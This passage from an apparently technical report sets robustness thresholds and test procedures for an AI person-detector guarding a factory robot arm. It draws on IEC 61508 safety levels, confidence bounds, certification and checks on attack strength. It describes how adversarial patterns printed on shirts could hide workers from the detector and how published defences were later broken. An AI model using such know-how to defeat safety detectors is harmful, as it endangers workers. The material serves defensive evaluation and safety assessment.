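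Effort is also harder to measure than length. A gifted tester may achieve more in eight hours than an average one does in a week, and an attack that took a specialist a month becomes trivial to repeat once somebody publishes it. A provider that relies on a grade should therefore review it whenever new attack tools appear.

The provider can measure a success rate by repeating the test with different people. For the chatbot, 20 testers with stated skills could each have eight hours and 500 prompts, and the provider would report the share who obtain the code. This still requires a fair number of testers, because even if all 20 fail, the true share of such attackers who would succeed could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Once one tester finds a prompt that works, the others should try it too, because real attackers share their methods.

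### Success rates across a range of budgets

Whatever the budget is measured in, a result at a single value can mislead. Suppose a buyer wants at most 5% of attacks to succeed with a pattern 40 cm square, and two detectors give these invented results:

| Side of the pattern | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1% | 2% |
| 30 cm | 2% | 4% |
| 40 cm | 4% | 7% |
| 50 cm | 31% | 11% |
| 60 cm | 68% | 17% |

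With a budget of 40 cm, detector A passes and detector B fails, but a 60 cm pattern on a worker's shirt would fool A four times as often as B. The maker of detector A would have a good reason to propose the 40 cm budget, and a buyer who saw only that result couldn't tell that A does worse at 60 cm.

A developer who trains a detector on patterns up to 40 cm may get one that works only up to that size, so a sharp rise in attack success just above the budget isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. The buyer still needs some margin, because patterns on real shirts may be larger than 40 cm.

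Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack success rate against the perturbation budget, increasing the budget until the attack succeeds every time. The plot also helps to check the attack. A larger budget gives the attacker more options, so the success rate should never fall as the budget grows. At a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If a developer's results contradict either expectation, the attack isn't working properly.

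For the factory detector, the curve may not reach 100%, because even a pattern that covers all of someone's clothes may not hide their outline. The tester can check the attack software separately by letting it alter the whole image. If it still can't make the detector miss people, the attack is probably faulty.

A developer can calculate the curve without a separate attack at every size by having software search for the smallest pattern that hides each person in the test images, then counting how many people each size would hide. The median of these smallest sizes is a useful summary. In the invented example, it is about 55 cm for detector A and more than 60 cm for detector B. The provider can confirm the most important points on the curve with printed shirts.

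The test should also use more than one kind of budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that tests image classifiers at five ℓ∞ budgets, from 1% to 30% of the brightness range, and with two other measures of the size of a change. The paper reports that using several measures reveals worst-case failures that a single measure would miss. A factory test could similarly vary the distance and lighting as well as the size of the pattern.

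The same method works for effort. The provider could report how many testers had obtained the chatbot's code after 10, 50, 100 and 500 prompts, rather than only after 500. In the experiment with lines drawn across handwritten digits, a successful attack took a median of six attempts, so a tester who stopped after one or two would have made the model look much more robust than it was.

A curve still needs an acceptance threshold, because someone has to decide which part of the curve counts. The buyer and provider should agree on the range before testing and set limits for at least two points, one at the expected budget and a looser one at a larger budget. If the limits were 5% for a 40 cm pattern and 20% for a 60 cm pattern, detector A would fail at 60 cm and detector B at 40 cm. The buyer would then have to ask for a better detector or rely more on the independent monitor, rather than install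 detector A on the basis of its 4% result.

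## Deriving a tolerable attack success rate from safety integrity levels

A provider that has specified an attack still needs a limit on how often it may succeed. The established method in machinery engineering is to decide how much harm is tolerable, work out how often a safety function may fail, and divide that limit among the possible causes. A provider can derive a tolerable attack success rate with the same arithmetic, but the result is less reliable than a limit on hardware faults, mainly because attackers learn from their attempts.

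### How IEC 61508 grades a safety function

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Under it, each safety function has a safety integrity level. In the factory, the function is to stop the arm before it can hit someone. The cameras, detector, independent monitor and stop circuit perform this function together.

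The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the risk, which engineers estimate from the probability and severity of harm. Suppose the risk assessment allows at most one serious injury per 10 million operating hours, and one dangerous failure in ten causes a serious injury. The safety function may then fail dangerously at most once per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, so it has to meet SIL 2.

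Engineers can also use categories instead of frequencies. As Lohn explains in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), car makers rate how severe an injury could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone could control it. A failure gets the highest automotive level, D, only if it has the worst rating on all three. If only the probability rating changes, from high to low, the level drops to B.

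The four levels in IEC 61508 have these ranges:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The last column is for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. Workers approach the arm every day, so the hourly limits apply. Under the last column, a SIL 2 function could fail on up to 1 approach in 100. With one approach every five hours, that would be 2 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures an hour, which is 2,000 times the hourly limit for SIL 2.

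A SIL also determines how engineers have to develop the function. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the tables in safety standards that list the measures for each development step and level. A low measured failure rate is therefore not enough for a detector to meet a SIL.

A safety integrity level applies to a whole safety function, not to the model alone. Lohn points out that individual components can be less reliable than the function as a whole if they are sufficiently independent of each other. A supplier that advertises a "SIL 2 neural network" should say which safety function it means and what else that function relies on.

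It is also unclear whether a SIL 2 function may use a neural network at all. IEC 61508's table of software techniques lists artificial intelligence as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, consider this a ban in practice and describe the machinery standard IEC 62061 as equally rigid. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, say the entry covers only AI that corrects faults in a running control system, which would make the system unpredictable, and not AI that engineers design into the function from the start. The entry's heading, "fault correction", supports their reading. Still, a provider should agree on this reading with its assessor before developing a SIL 2 function around a neural network.

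### The calculation for the factory detector

The whole function must stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2. A dangerous failure here means that someone reaches the danger zone while the arm keeps moving. Suppose the provider allots a tenth of the limit, 10⁻⁷ per hour, to attacks. Suppose also that someone tries to get past the detector once per 1,000 operating hours, and that the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the people whom the pattern hides from the detector.

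An attack causes a dangerous failure only if the detector and the monitor both miss the person, so

attempts per hour × attack success rate × share missed by the monitor ≤ 10⁻⁷

attack success rate ≤ 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 10⁻² = 1%.

A machine that runs for 5,000 hours a year would face about five attempted attacks a year. At a success rate of 1%, attacks would cause one dangerous failure in 2,000 years. A manufacturer with 1,000 such machines in use should expect one such failure every two years.

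The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Tolerable attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Attacks get half of the total limit instead of a tenth | 5% |
| One attempt per 100 hours | 0.1% |
| One attempt per 50 hours | 0.05% |
| The monitor misses 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| The pattern also defeats the monitor | 0.01% |

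The 1% depends on the monitor. If the monitor misses everyone the detector misses, the figure falls to 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 0.01%, as the last row shows.

The monitor doesn't have to fail every time to ruin the calculation. Suppose one wearer in ten is bending over a jammed part and hardly moving, and the monitor, which only detects movement, misses all of them. It misses 1 in 100 of the others. Its overall miss rate is then

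0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9%,

and the tolerable attack success rate falls to about 0.09%.

A provider could easily overlook this by testing the monitor with people walking about in ordinary clothes. The calculation has to use the monitor's miss rate for the approaches on which the pattern works. Workers clearing a jam may be harder for both systems to spot, so the provider should test both on the same approaches and count how often they fail together.

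### Sharing the limit with other failures

Attacks get only a tenth of the limit in this example because the rest must cover other failures. Engineers normally reserve shares of the limit for hardware faults and deal with software mistakes through careful development. Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, argue that a trained model needs a share as well, because it has some probability of error even when its developers make no mistakes.

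Their example is a SIL 1 function that is rarely used and may fail on at most 10% of demands. They allocate 5% to hardware and 5% to the model, which sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. The model's share also has to cover uncertainty about its error rate, so they allow only 2.5% for dangerous misclassifications, whose rate they calculate from pessimistic estimates of the data's mean and spread. The remaining 2.5% covers the chance that either estimate wasn't pessimistic enough.

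The factory's provider could likewise require an attack success rate somewhat below 1% in the test, to leave room for uncertainty. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the developer knows what kind of distribution the data follow. The example also doesn't include attacks.

Ordinary misses are the more urgent problem in the factory. Suppose ten machines run for 5,000 hours a year each, and together they see 10,000 approaches a year, 50 of them by people wearing a pattern. That is one attempt per 1,000 hours, as before, and one approach of any kind every five hours. If the detector misses 2% of people in ordinary clothing and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those, the rate of dangerous failures is

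0.2 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

A 2% miss rate is 40 times the 0.05% limit for the whole function. If the provider allocated half of that limit to ordinary misses, the detector could miss only 0.025% of people in ordinary clothing, or 1 in 4,000. If the detector still missed 2% of them, a provider who spent a year reducing the attack success rate from 5% to 1% would be working on the smaller problem.

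Other authors have found similar gaps. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers apply many of the usual safety measures. Lohn calculates that a system classifying ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours. The best classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than 1 in 100 images on a standard test.

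Lohn's calculation counts every misclassified image as a failure, which is too strict for the factory, where a miss in a single image rarely matters. The provider should instead count failures over a person's whole approach to the arm, with and without a pattern. The 2% in the calculation above must be the share of people the detector misses for long enough that they can reach the moving arm, so a provider that has only measured misses per image can't use the formula yet.

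### Attackers who learn from their attempts

The calculation uses an attempt rate of once per 1,000 hours, but nobody has measured how often workers wear adversarial patterns. DGUV's surveys of defeated safeguards don't help much because they give the share of machines affected, which doesn't convert into attempts per hour.

The provider can replace this guess with a cautious upper limit by counting how often a worker has a motive. If the arm jams once every 50 hours and every jam leads to an attempt, the tolerable success rate is 0.05%. Most jams probably wouldn't lead to an attempt, but the provider can look up how often the machine jams and an assessor can check the record, which isn't possible for workers' intentions.

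The attempt rate also depends on the success rate. Few people would keep wearing an odd shirt that works 1% of the time. Suppose somebody publishes a better pattern that works 20% of the time, and attempts become ten times as frequent because word gets around. Attacks then cause

10⁻² × 0.2 × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour,

or 200 times their share. A twentyfold increase in the success rate accounts for only part of that. With hardware, engineers can usually treat the two factors as separate, because a worn relay doesn't make people use the machine more often.

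This feedback can also help the provider, because people are less likely to try a pattern that almost never defeats the detector. However, the provider shouldn't count on this without evidence from machines in use.

Persistence is another difficulty. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The hourly calculation already allows for this if the attempts are spread over 100,000 operating hours. But a determined worker might make 100 attempts in a week without going near the arm. In the Fraunhofer design, the arm slows when someone enters the middle zone. A worker could stand still at the edge of that zone in one shirt after another and watch whether the arm slows.

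Once a pattern works, the worker can use it again. Suppose 1 pattern in 100 fools the detector, and does so every time. A test with many different patterns would report an average success rate of 1%, and the detector would pass. After someone has found the one that works, the success rate for that shirt is 100%. At an unchanged attempt rate, attacks cause

10⁻³ × 1 × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour,

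ten times the limit for the whole function. Colleagues can also borrow the shirt or print their own.

The provider should therefore apply the derived limit to the most effective pattern the testers can find, rather than to the average over all patterns. The 1% limit then means that even this pattern fools the detector on no more than 1 approach in 100, across the distances, postures and lighting in the specification. This makes the test harder to pass, but it is more realistic, because a worker who found a pattern that works would keep using it.

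The monitor can also help to catch a working pattern early. If it misses 1 in 100 of the people whom the pattern hides, it detects movement for the other 99 where the detector finds nobody. If the machine then stays stopped until a supervisor has investigated the cause, there is a 99% chance of discovering a new pattern the first time it works. The chance is lower for workers who hardly move, and merely logging the event does not help if nobody reads the log.

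### Whether a failure rate can describe a model

Some critics object to the whole approach because IEC 61508 treats software differently from hardware. Hardware can fail at random, for instance when a component wears out. Other failures are systematic, which means they have a deterministic link to their cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, repeats this definition from IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

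A printed pattern fits that definition well, because the same shirt in the same position and light produces the same miss until someone retrains the model or changes the system around it. Adler and Klaes point out that safety standards apply their numerical targets only to random hardware faults and classify all software faults as systematic. On this view, the 1% has no formal standing under IEC 61508.

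Aviation and military standards also tend to avoid quantifying software reliability. Lohn quotes a warning in the aviation software standard DO-178C that developers can't quantify the likelihood of a software error as they do for random hardware failures. Lohn still uses the failure rates as a rough guide, arguing that AI developers need some idea of the reliability that critical systems require.

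Braband and Schäbe disagree with the strict separation. They argue that a trained model is a statistical model, so its behaviour can be statistically predictable even if nobody can predict each output. That justifies an error rate, but only if the training and test data represent the system's operating conditions. TR 5469 makes the same assumption when it discusses statistical evaluation.

An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing an input that is rare in the test data and that the model gets wrong. Braband and Schäbe's argument therefore supports a failure rate for ordinary misses better than one for attacks. A rate for a particular pattern can still be meaningful, because the wearer's distance, posture and lighting vary between approaches and the provider can sample those conditions. However, the provider has no way to sample patterns that haven't been designed yet.

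Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, come closest to a ready-made formula. Their work belongs to a Japanese project called SEAMS, which wrote safety guidelines for machine learning. They take a criterion from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people around machinery:

P > 1 − L/D,

where P is the required probability of a safe output, L is the limit on dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour.

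If L is the attack share of 10⁻⁷ and D is one attempt per 1,000 hours, P must exceed 99.99%. This matches the 0.01% in the table above because the formula leaves out the monitor. For SIL 3, Morikawa and Matsubara give a required probability of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to four demands an hour at the upper limit for that level.

The worked example is a distance-measuring model whose errors follow a normal distribution, so large errors are extremely rare and the developer can calculate their probability. Assuming a normal distribution is reasonable for sensor noise but not for deliberate attacks, so a provider can use the formula for attacks only if P comes from attacked inputs.

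Morikawa and Matsubara also believe that current functional safety standards don't accept software requirements that include an explicit probability of failure. An assessor who shares this view might reject a requirement that the detector "shall miss no more than 1% of people wearing the pattern", whatever the percentage.

Adler and Klaes prefer an assurance case for each system to new tables that list AI safety measures for each SIL, perhaps with adversarial training (training the model on attacked inputs) from SIL 2 upwards. The measures for AI at SIL 2 should be as effective as those for ordinary software at SIL 2. But safety standards give neither the effectiveness of the ordinary measures nor a way to measure it, so a standards committee writing the tables would have nothing to compare with.

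These objections are convincing against the claim that a detector with a 1% attack success rate "achieves SIL 2". They are weaker against using the derived figure as an upper limit, because the calculation is better evidence for rejecting a detector than for accepting one. If the best available estimates show that attacks alone would cause more dangerous failures than the function may have in total, careful development cannot make that acceptable.

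### Relying on the monitor instead

A provider can avoid many of these difficulties by making a conventional device responsible for safety. Braband and Schäbe see only two ways to use AI without an extensive safety assessment of the model. Either the AI's errors have no critical consequences, or a simpler system with the necessary SIL checks every dangerous decision and can block it.

According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the second option requires engineers to show that the monitor and the model are sufficiently independent, by looking for causes that could disable both and for failures in one that could spread to the other. The monitor must also meet the SIL that the model would otherwise have needed. If both conditions are met, the developer can treat the model as if it weren't safety-related.

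In the factory, a monitor that missed at most 1 in 10,000 people would keep attacks within their share even if the pattern fooled the detector every time:

10⁻³ × 1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

With one approach every five hours, a monitor that replaced the detector altogether would have to miss fewer than 1 person in 200,000 to stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour. A monitor that only detects movement is unlikely to manage that, because workers sometimes keep still. A fence or a light curtain (a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone breaks them) would be more realistic.

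However, the conventional device may cancel out the benefit of the AI. In the Fraunhofer design, for example, a monitor that stopped the arm for any moving object would also stop it for automated vehicles. Adler and Klaes describe the same conflict more generally. Traditional protective measures are simple and use little information about the situation, which makes them easier to assess but often reduces performance.

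Another option is to use several models. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest three or more, with different inputs or with different designs and training data. If a pattern independently fooled each of three detectors on 10% of approaches, it would fool all three on 0.1%. But adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another, as TR 5469 notes, so the pattern may fool all three on close to 10%. Using different sensors, such as a depth camera alongside a colour camera, is more promising because printing a pattern on a shirt doesn't change the wearer's shape.

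The provider would still have to test the combination against a pattern designed to defeat all of its parts. Multiplying the three separate success rates is acceptable only if that test shows the detectors fail independently.

### What the documents on AI and functional safety provide

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, and BSI, the British standards body, lists it as current. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It classifies AI by how a safety function uses it and by how well existing safety standards apply to the technology. The factory detector falls into the most critical usage level, A1, because it makes decisions automatically within a safety function. If a conventional device ensured safety and the detector only reduced the risk further, the detector could fall into level C.

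Existing standards are sufficient for the first of the three technology classes, Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods for Class III. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III. A provider who wants to use a neural network at level A1 therefore has to show that additional methods can reduce the risk enough.

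TR 5469 partly supports this derivation. It says that when the safety of a core function can't be proved outright, acceptable failure rates should come from the whole system's failure-rate goals, with a suitable justification. It also treats thresholds as part of an overall argument that must fit general principles of risk acceptance, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a provider who could cheaply reduce the attack success rate from 1% to 0.2% should do so, even if 1% is within the calculated limit.

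The clause on adversarial attacks describes attacks and defences but sets no maximum success rate. It advises developers to evaluate how attacks would affect safety before choosing countermeasures, and notes that the effect depends on the surrounding system, including the camera. An earlier note warns that the properties that make a system resilient to attack can conflict with those that make it functionally safe. For example, a defence could make the detector miss more people in ordinary clothing.

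In this clause, TR 5469 says that it can be appropriate to omit protection if the only possible victims of an attack are also the possible attackers. This advice is risky for the factory, because a provider might argue that a worker who wears the shirt endangers only themselves. That argument fails if a colleague works near the same arm. It is also hard to reconcile with the general principle, which TR 5469 repeats, that a risk assessment covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

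An annex comes close to the kind of table that Adler and Klaes discuss. Based on a Japanese guideline, it lists techniques for low, middle and high robustness requirements. Low requirements call for basic techniques such as cross-validation, which repeats training and testing on different parts of the data. Middle requirements add adversarial training and tests with adversarial examples. High requirements add an evaluation of the "maximum safe radius", the distance within which no change to an input alters the output. These three grades aren't SILs, and the list sets no limit on the attack success rate that remains after a developer applies the techniques.

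The successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification. According to DIN's project page, Part 1 will contain requirements on processes, methods and architectures for AI in safety functions, and developers are meant to use it with existing functional safety standards. BSI's notice says that Part 2 gives guidance, Part 3 gives examples, and the series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

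ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A provider should check the current stage of all three parts before citing them. The published scopes don't mention a numerical limit on attacks, and the "general considerations" on security are unlikely to include one.

Car makers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for the document to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. It focuses instead on helping developers build an assurance argument for each project. It also leaves hazard and risk analysis to other automotive standards, so it doesn't determine how much risk an AI component may contribute.

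The document has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and another on "metrics, measurements and threshold design", each only a page or two long. They may help a developer choose and justify a threshold, but they are too short to contain separate limits for many kinds of attack and vehicle function.

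## Testing whether the threshold is met

A test with too few attempts can make the factory detector look more robust than it is. A weak attack can have the same effect, no matter how many attempts the test includes.

### How many attempts the test needs

Suppose the provider's limit is 1%, which relies on the independent monitor, or 0.01% if the pattern also defeats the monitor. The tester counts one person's whole approach to the arm as one attempt. If the true success rate is p, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% when p equals the limit:

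(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Showing that a limit of 1% is met therefore takes 299 attempts without a success, and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956. At two minutes per attempt, that is about 10 hours of walking for the looser limit and 1,000 hours for the stricter one.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true rate were 1% or higher, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would include a successful attack. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this detector's true rate is below the limit.

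If some attempts succeed, the tester can calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the true success rate at which that many successes or fewer would occur 5% of the time.

| Successes in 1,000 attempts | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Meets a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | No |

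With five successes, the detector still fails even though the observed rate is half the limit. It would pass under the rule in ISO's draft, which compares the measured rate directly with the threshold.

These bounds are one-sided. Many statistics programs instead report a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end for four successes is 1.02%, so the requirement has to specify which kind to use.

Good detectors can also easily fail the smallest possible test. If a detector's true rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, there is only a 55% chance that none of the 299 attempts succeeds. The same detector has about a 95% chance of passing a test of 1,000 attempts that allows four successes. A provider with a good detector therefore has a reason to pay for the longer test.

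### When attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance and that the mix of people, postures, distances and lighting matches the conditions the limit is meant to cover. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is the easiest assumption to get wrong.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used 540 photographs of 30 types of printed patch, taken at different distances, angles and light levels. If a tester with the same number of images found no successful attack, and all 540 were independent, the result would support an upper limit of 0.55% on the attack success rate. But if each patch either works in all of its images or in none, the tester has made only 30 independent attempts, which support a limit of 9.5%.

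The truth is usually somewhere in between. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of attempts as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ measures how alike one person's attempts are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If 15 people make 20 approaches each and ρ is 0.1, the 300 approaches are worth about 103. With no successes, they support a limit of roughly 2.9%, well short of 1%. Recruiting more people helps more than asking the same 15 to keep walking.

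If the limit applies separately to each combination of posture and light level, each combination needs its own sample. With four postures and three light levels, the tester needs 12 × 299 = 3,588 approaches, which take about 120 hours. Spreading 299 approaches over the 12 combinations leaves about 25 for each, and even if all 25 fail, they can't support a limit lower than 11%.

The tester should also separate the search for a pattern from the measurement. They might try 50 patterns on a few approaches each, then measure the most effective one on new approaches. Some patterns do well in the search by luck, so including the search approaches in the measurement would distort the rate. If several patterns look equally promising, the tester can measure them all and require the detector to pass against each one.

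### What failed attacks and certificates prove

When an attack fails, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better alteration. Certificates err in the other direction, because an image may be safe even if nobody can prove it. For the same test images and budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

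One common way to certify an image is interval bound propagation. Software starts with the range that the budget allows for each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. If the correct answer still has the highest score in the worst case, no change within the budget can alter the network's answer. But the software combines extremes that may never occur together, so its ranges are often much too wide.

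Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the running time of exact methods of certifying robustness can grow exponentially. They also report that adversarial training tends to produce networks that are hard to certify, while training for certification often reduces ordinary accuracy. A low certified figure for an adversarially trained detector is therefore weak evidence that the detector lacks robustness.

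The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be large. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), the attacker may replace words in a document with synonyms. One ordinarily trained text classifier had a certified accuracy of 0% and an accuracy under attack of about 50%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere in that range.

Under a contract that requires 70% robust accuracy on a fixed set of images, a model with 72% certified accuracy passes and one with 68% accuracy under attack fails. If a model's certified accuracy is below 70% but its accuracy under attack is above 70%, the provider can look for tighter certificates and the assessor can look for stronger attacks. Until one of them succeeds, the evidence that the model meets the threshold depends on how strong the attack was.

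Before interpreting a gap between the attack and certified figures, the assessor should check that both measure the same thing. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a gap of up to 30 percentage points. Its defence classifies 200 noisy copies of each input and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to derive a certificate from how consistent the classifications are. The paper attributes the gap to the small number of copies. But its attack figure counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while its certified figure counts all inputs. The two figures also measure the budget differently.

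Certificates and attack results are also challenged in different ways. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a single counterexample within the certified budget refutes a certificate. A claim of 76% robust accuracy already allows for failures, so one more fooled image doesn't refute it. Attacking a certified model is therefore a useful check on the certification software. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports such a check, in which accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy at every budget, as it should be.

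*Position* (2025), a paper on certification and security, objects that a certificate guarantees only that the output won't change, not that it is right. A detector that misses a crouching worker could have a valid certificate for the answer "no person", so certified accuracy doesn't count wrong answers. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof covers only the tested images. The sample-size calculation therefore still applies to everyone else who walks past the camera.

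Certification is possible for printed patterns, but restrictive. Zheng and colleagues included two certified defences in their comparison, one of which requires the developer to state the number and size of the patches in advance. With a single patch, both scored about 69% average precision on one detector, compared with 87% for the best uncertified defence and 32% for no defence. These scores come from one attack, so a better patch could reduce the 87%. Even so, a provider would find it hard to give up 18 points for a guarantee that covers only patches of the expected number and size.

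### Checking that the attack works

An uncertified pass is only as reliable as the attack used in the test, so the tester needs evidence that the attack was strong. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes several comparisons that can expose a faulty attack.

| Check | Sign of a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| Compare a many-step attack with a single-step one | The single step succeeds more often |
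| Double the number of steps | The success rate rises, so the attack had stopped too early |
| Start from about ten random points | Some starting points give much better results |
| Compare an attacker who has the model with one who can only query it | The attacker who can only query succeeds more often |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes per image | Noise fools the model where the attack failed |
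| Attack a similar model without the defence | The attack still fails |
| Fix any random choices the defence makes | The attack still fails |

Many of these checks test for gradient masking. An attacker with a copy of the model uses the gradient to calculate how to change each pixel, and a defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks that rely on the gradient then fail, while simpler ones that don't need it may succeed.

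The check on an undefended model matters most for the factory, because a faded print or an unsuitable camera angle can stop a good pattern from working. If a pattern doesn't hide anyone from an undefended detector, its failure against the defended one is not evidence of robustness.

Carlini and colleagues want testers to combine the results of different attacks image by image. If one attack fools 10 images out of 100 and another fools a different 10, each has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on 20 images. They warn against testing only with the attack that the developer used in training, and against relying on the single-step fast gradient sign method, which ISO's draft lists among its suggestions. They also warn against following their own checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every check.

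AutoAttack, the sequence of attacks that RobustBench runs, automates part of this work. It became popular for its variety of attacks, fixed settings and automatic convergence checks, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). The fixed settings make results comparable, but they are not adapted to the defence being tested. An assessor should treat AutoAttack as the minimum test for an image classifier, and then try to break the defence with attacks adapted to it.

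*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows why the number of steps matters. It tests defences that clean up images before a model uses them. When the researchers ran their attack for more steps and added a fresh start, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points for one defence and by 15 for another. They tested only 20 web pages, so the uncertainty range for the larger fall was 2.5 to 30 points. The longer run showed that the original attack had stopped too early, but a tester would need more pages to find out how much of the fall in accuracy the original attack had missed.

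Strong attacks can also be expensive. *Keep It Real* (2025) used about 2,000 hours of GPU time on one experiment against a defence of this kind, then stopped because of the cost. A provider's test report should state how much computing the attack used, so that readers can tell whether the attack failed because the defence held or because the testers ran out of budget.

Even a well-known attack can fail because of the software that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 conference paper by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, lists three recurring flaws in robustness tests. Researchers use different models and metrics, so their results aren't comparable. Software libraries contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the originals. Some attacks get far more computation than others.

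AttackBench gives 102 attacks the same limit on computing and compares each with the best results from all of them combined. A score of 100% means that an attack matches the combined results at every perturbation size. One gradient attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts. A provider that happened to install the weaker version would overstate its model's robustness without being dishonest. The tester should therefore name the library and version, and first run the software on a model with known weaknesses.

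### Results that later attacks overturned

Defences reported to be robust have often failed under later attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the record. Early adaptive attacks evaded all ten detection methods they were tried on. Later work bypassed seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and then all thirteen in a set published between 2018 and 2020. These aren't failure rates for defences in general, because researchers tend to choose targets they expect to break, and failed attacks are harder to publish. Still, many of these defences had passed their developers' own tests.

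Purification defences add random noise to an image, then use an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes. The original paper on one such defence, DiffPure, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). A later evaluation measured it at 62.11%.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) found errors in how earlier testers had calculated the gradients. Correcting them lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05%. They also objected that testers had run the random process only once per attacked image. With ten runs per image, robust accuracy was 17.19% if any error counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.45% if the defence took a majority vote.

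MimicDiffusion, a newer defence, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. In a test with corrected gradients and 128 runs per image, it classified only 2.73% of images correctly in every run, and 25.78% correctly by majority vote.

Counting any error as a failure is appropriate when an attacker can resubmit the same image until it gets through. The majority vote is a better match for the factory detector, where one missed frame rarely matters. The fall from 92.67% to 25.78% is still far too large to be explained by the scoring rule.

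Kassis and colleagues used 256 test images. That is plenty to refute a claim of 92.67%, but it couldn't support a 1% limit on attack success, because even 256 failed attacks leave an upper bound of 1.2%. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard purification defences fall to 0.0% robust accuracy under another of the DiffBreak attacks, and reports that its own defence holds up much better. But these tests used only 64 images, too few to support a limit below 4.6% whatever the result. The attack also isn't bound by the 8/255 budget, so its success doesn't refute a claim made for that budget, though a buyer might still reasonably care about it.

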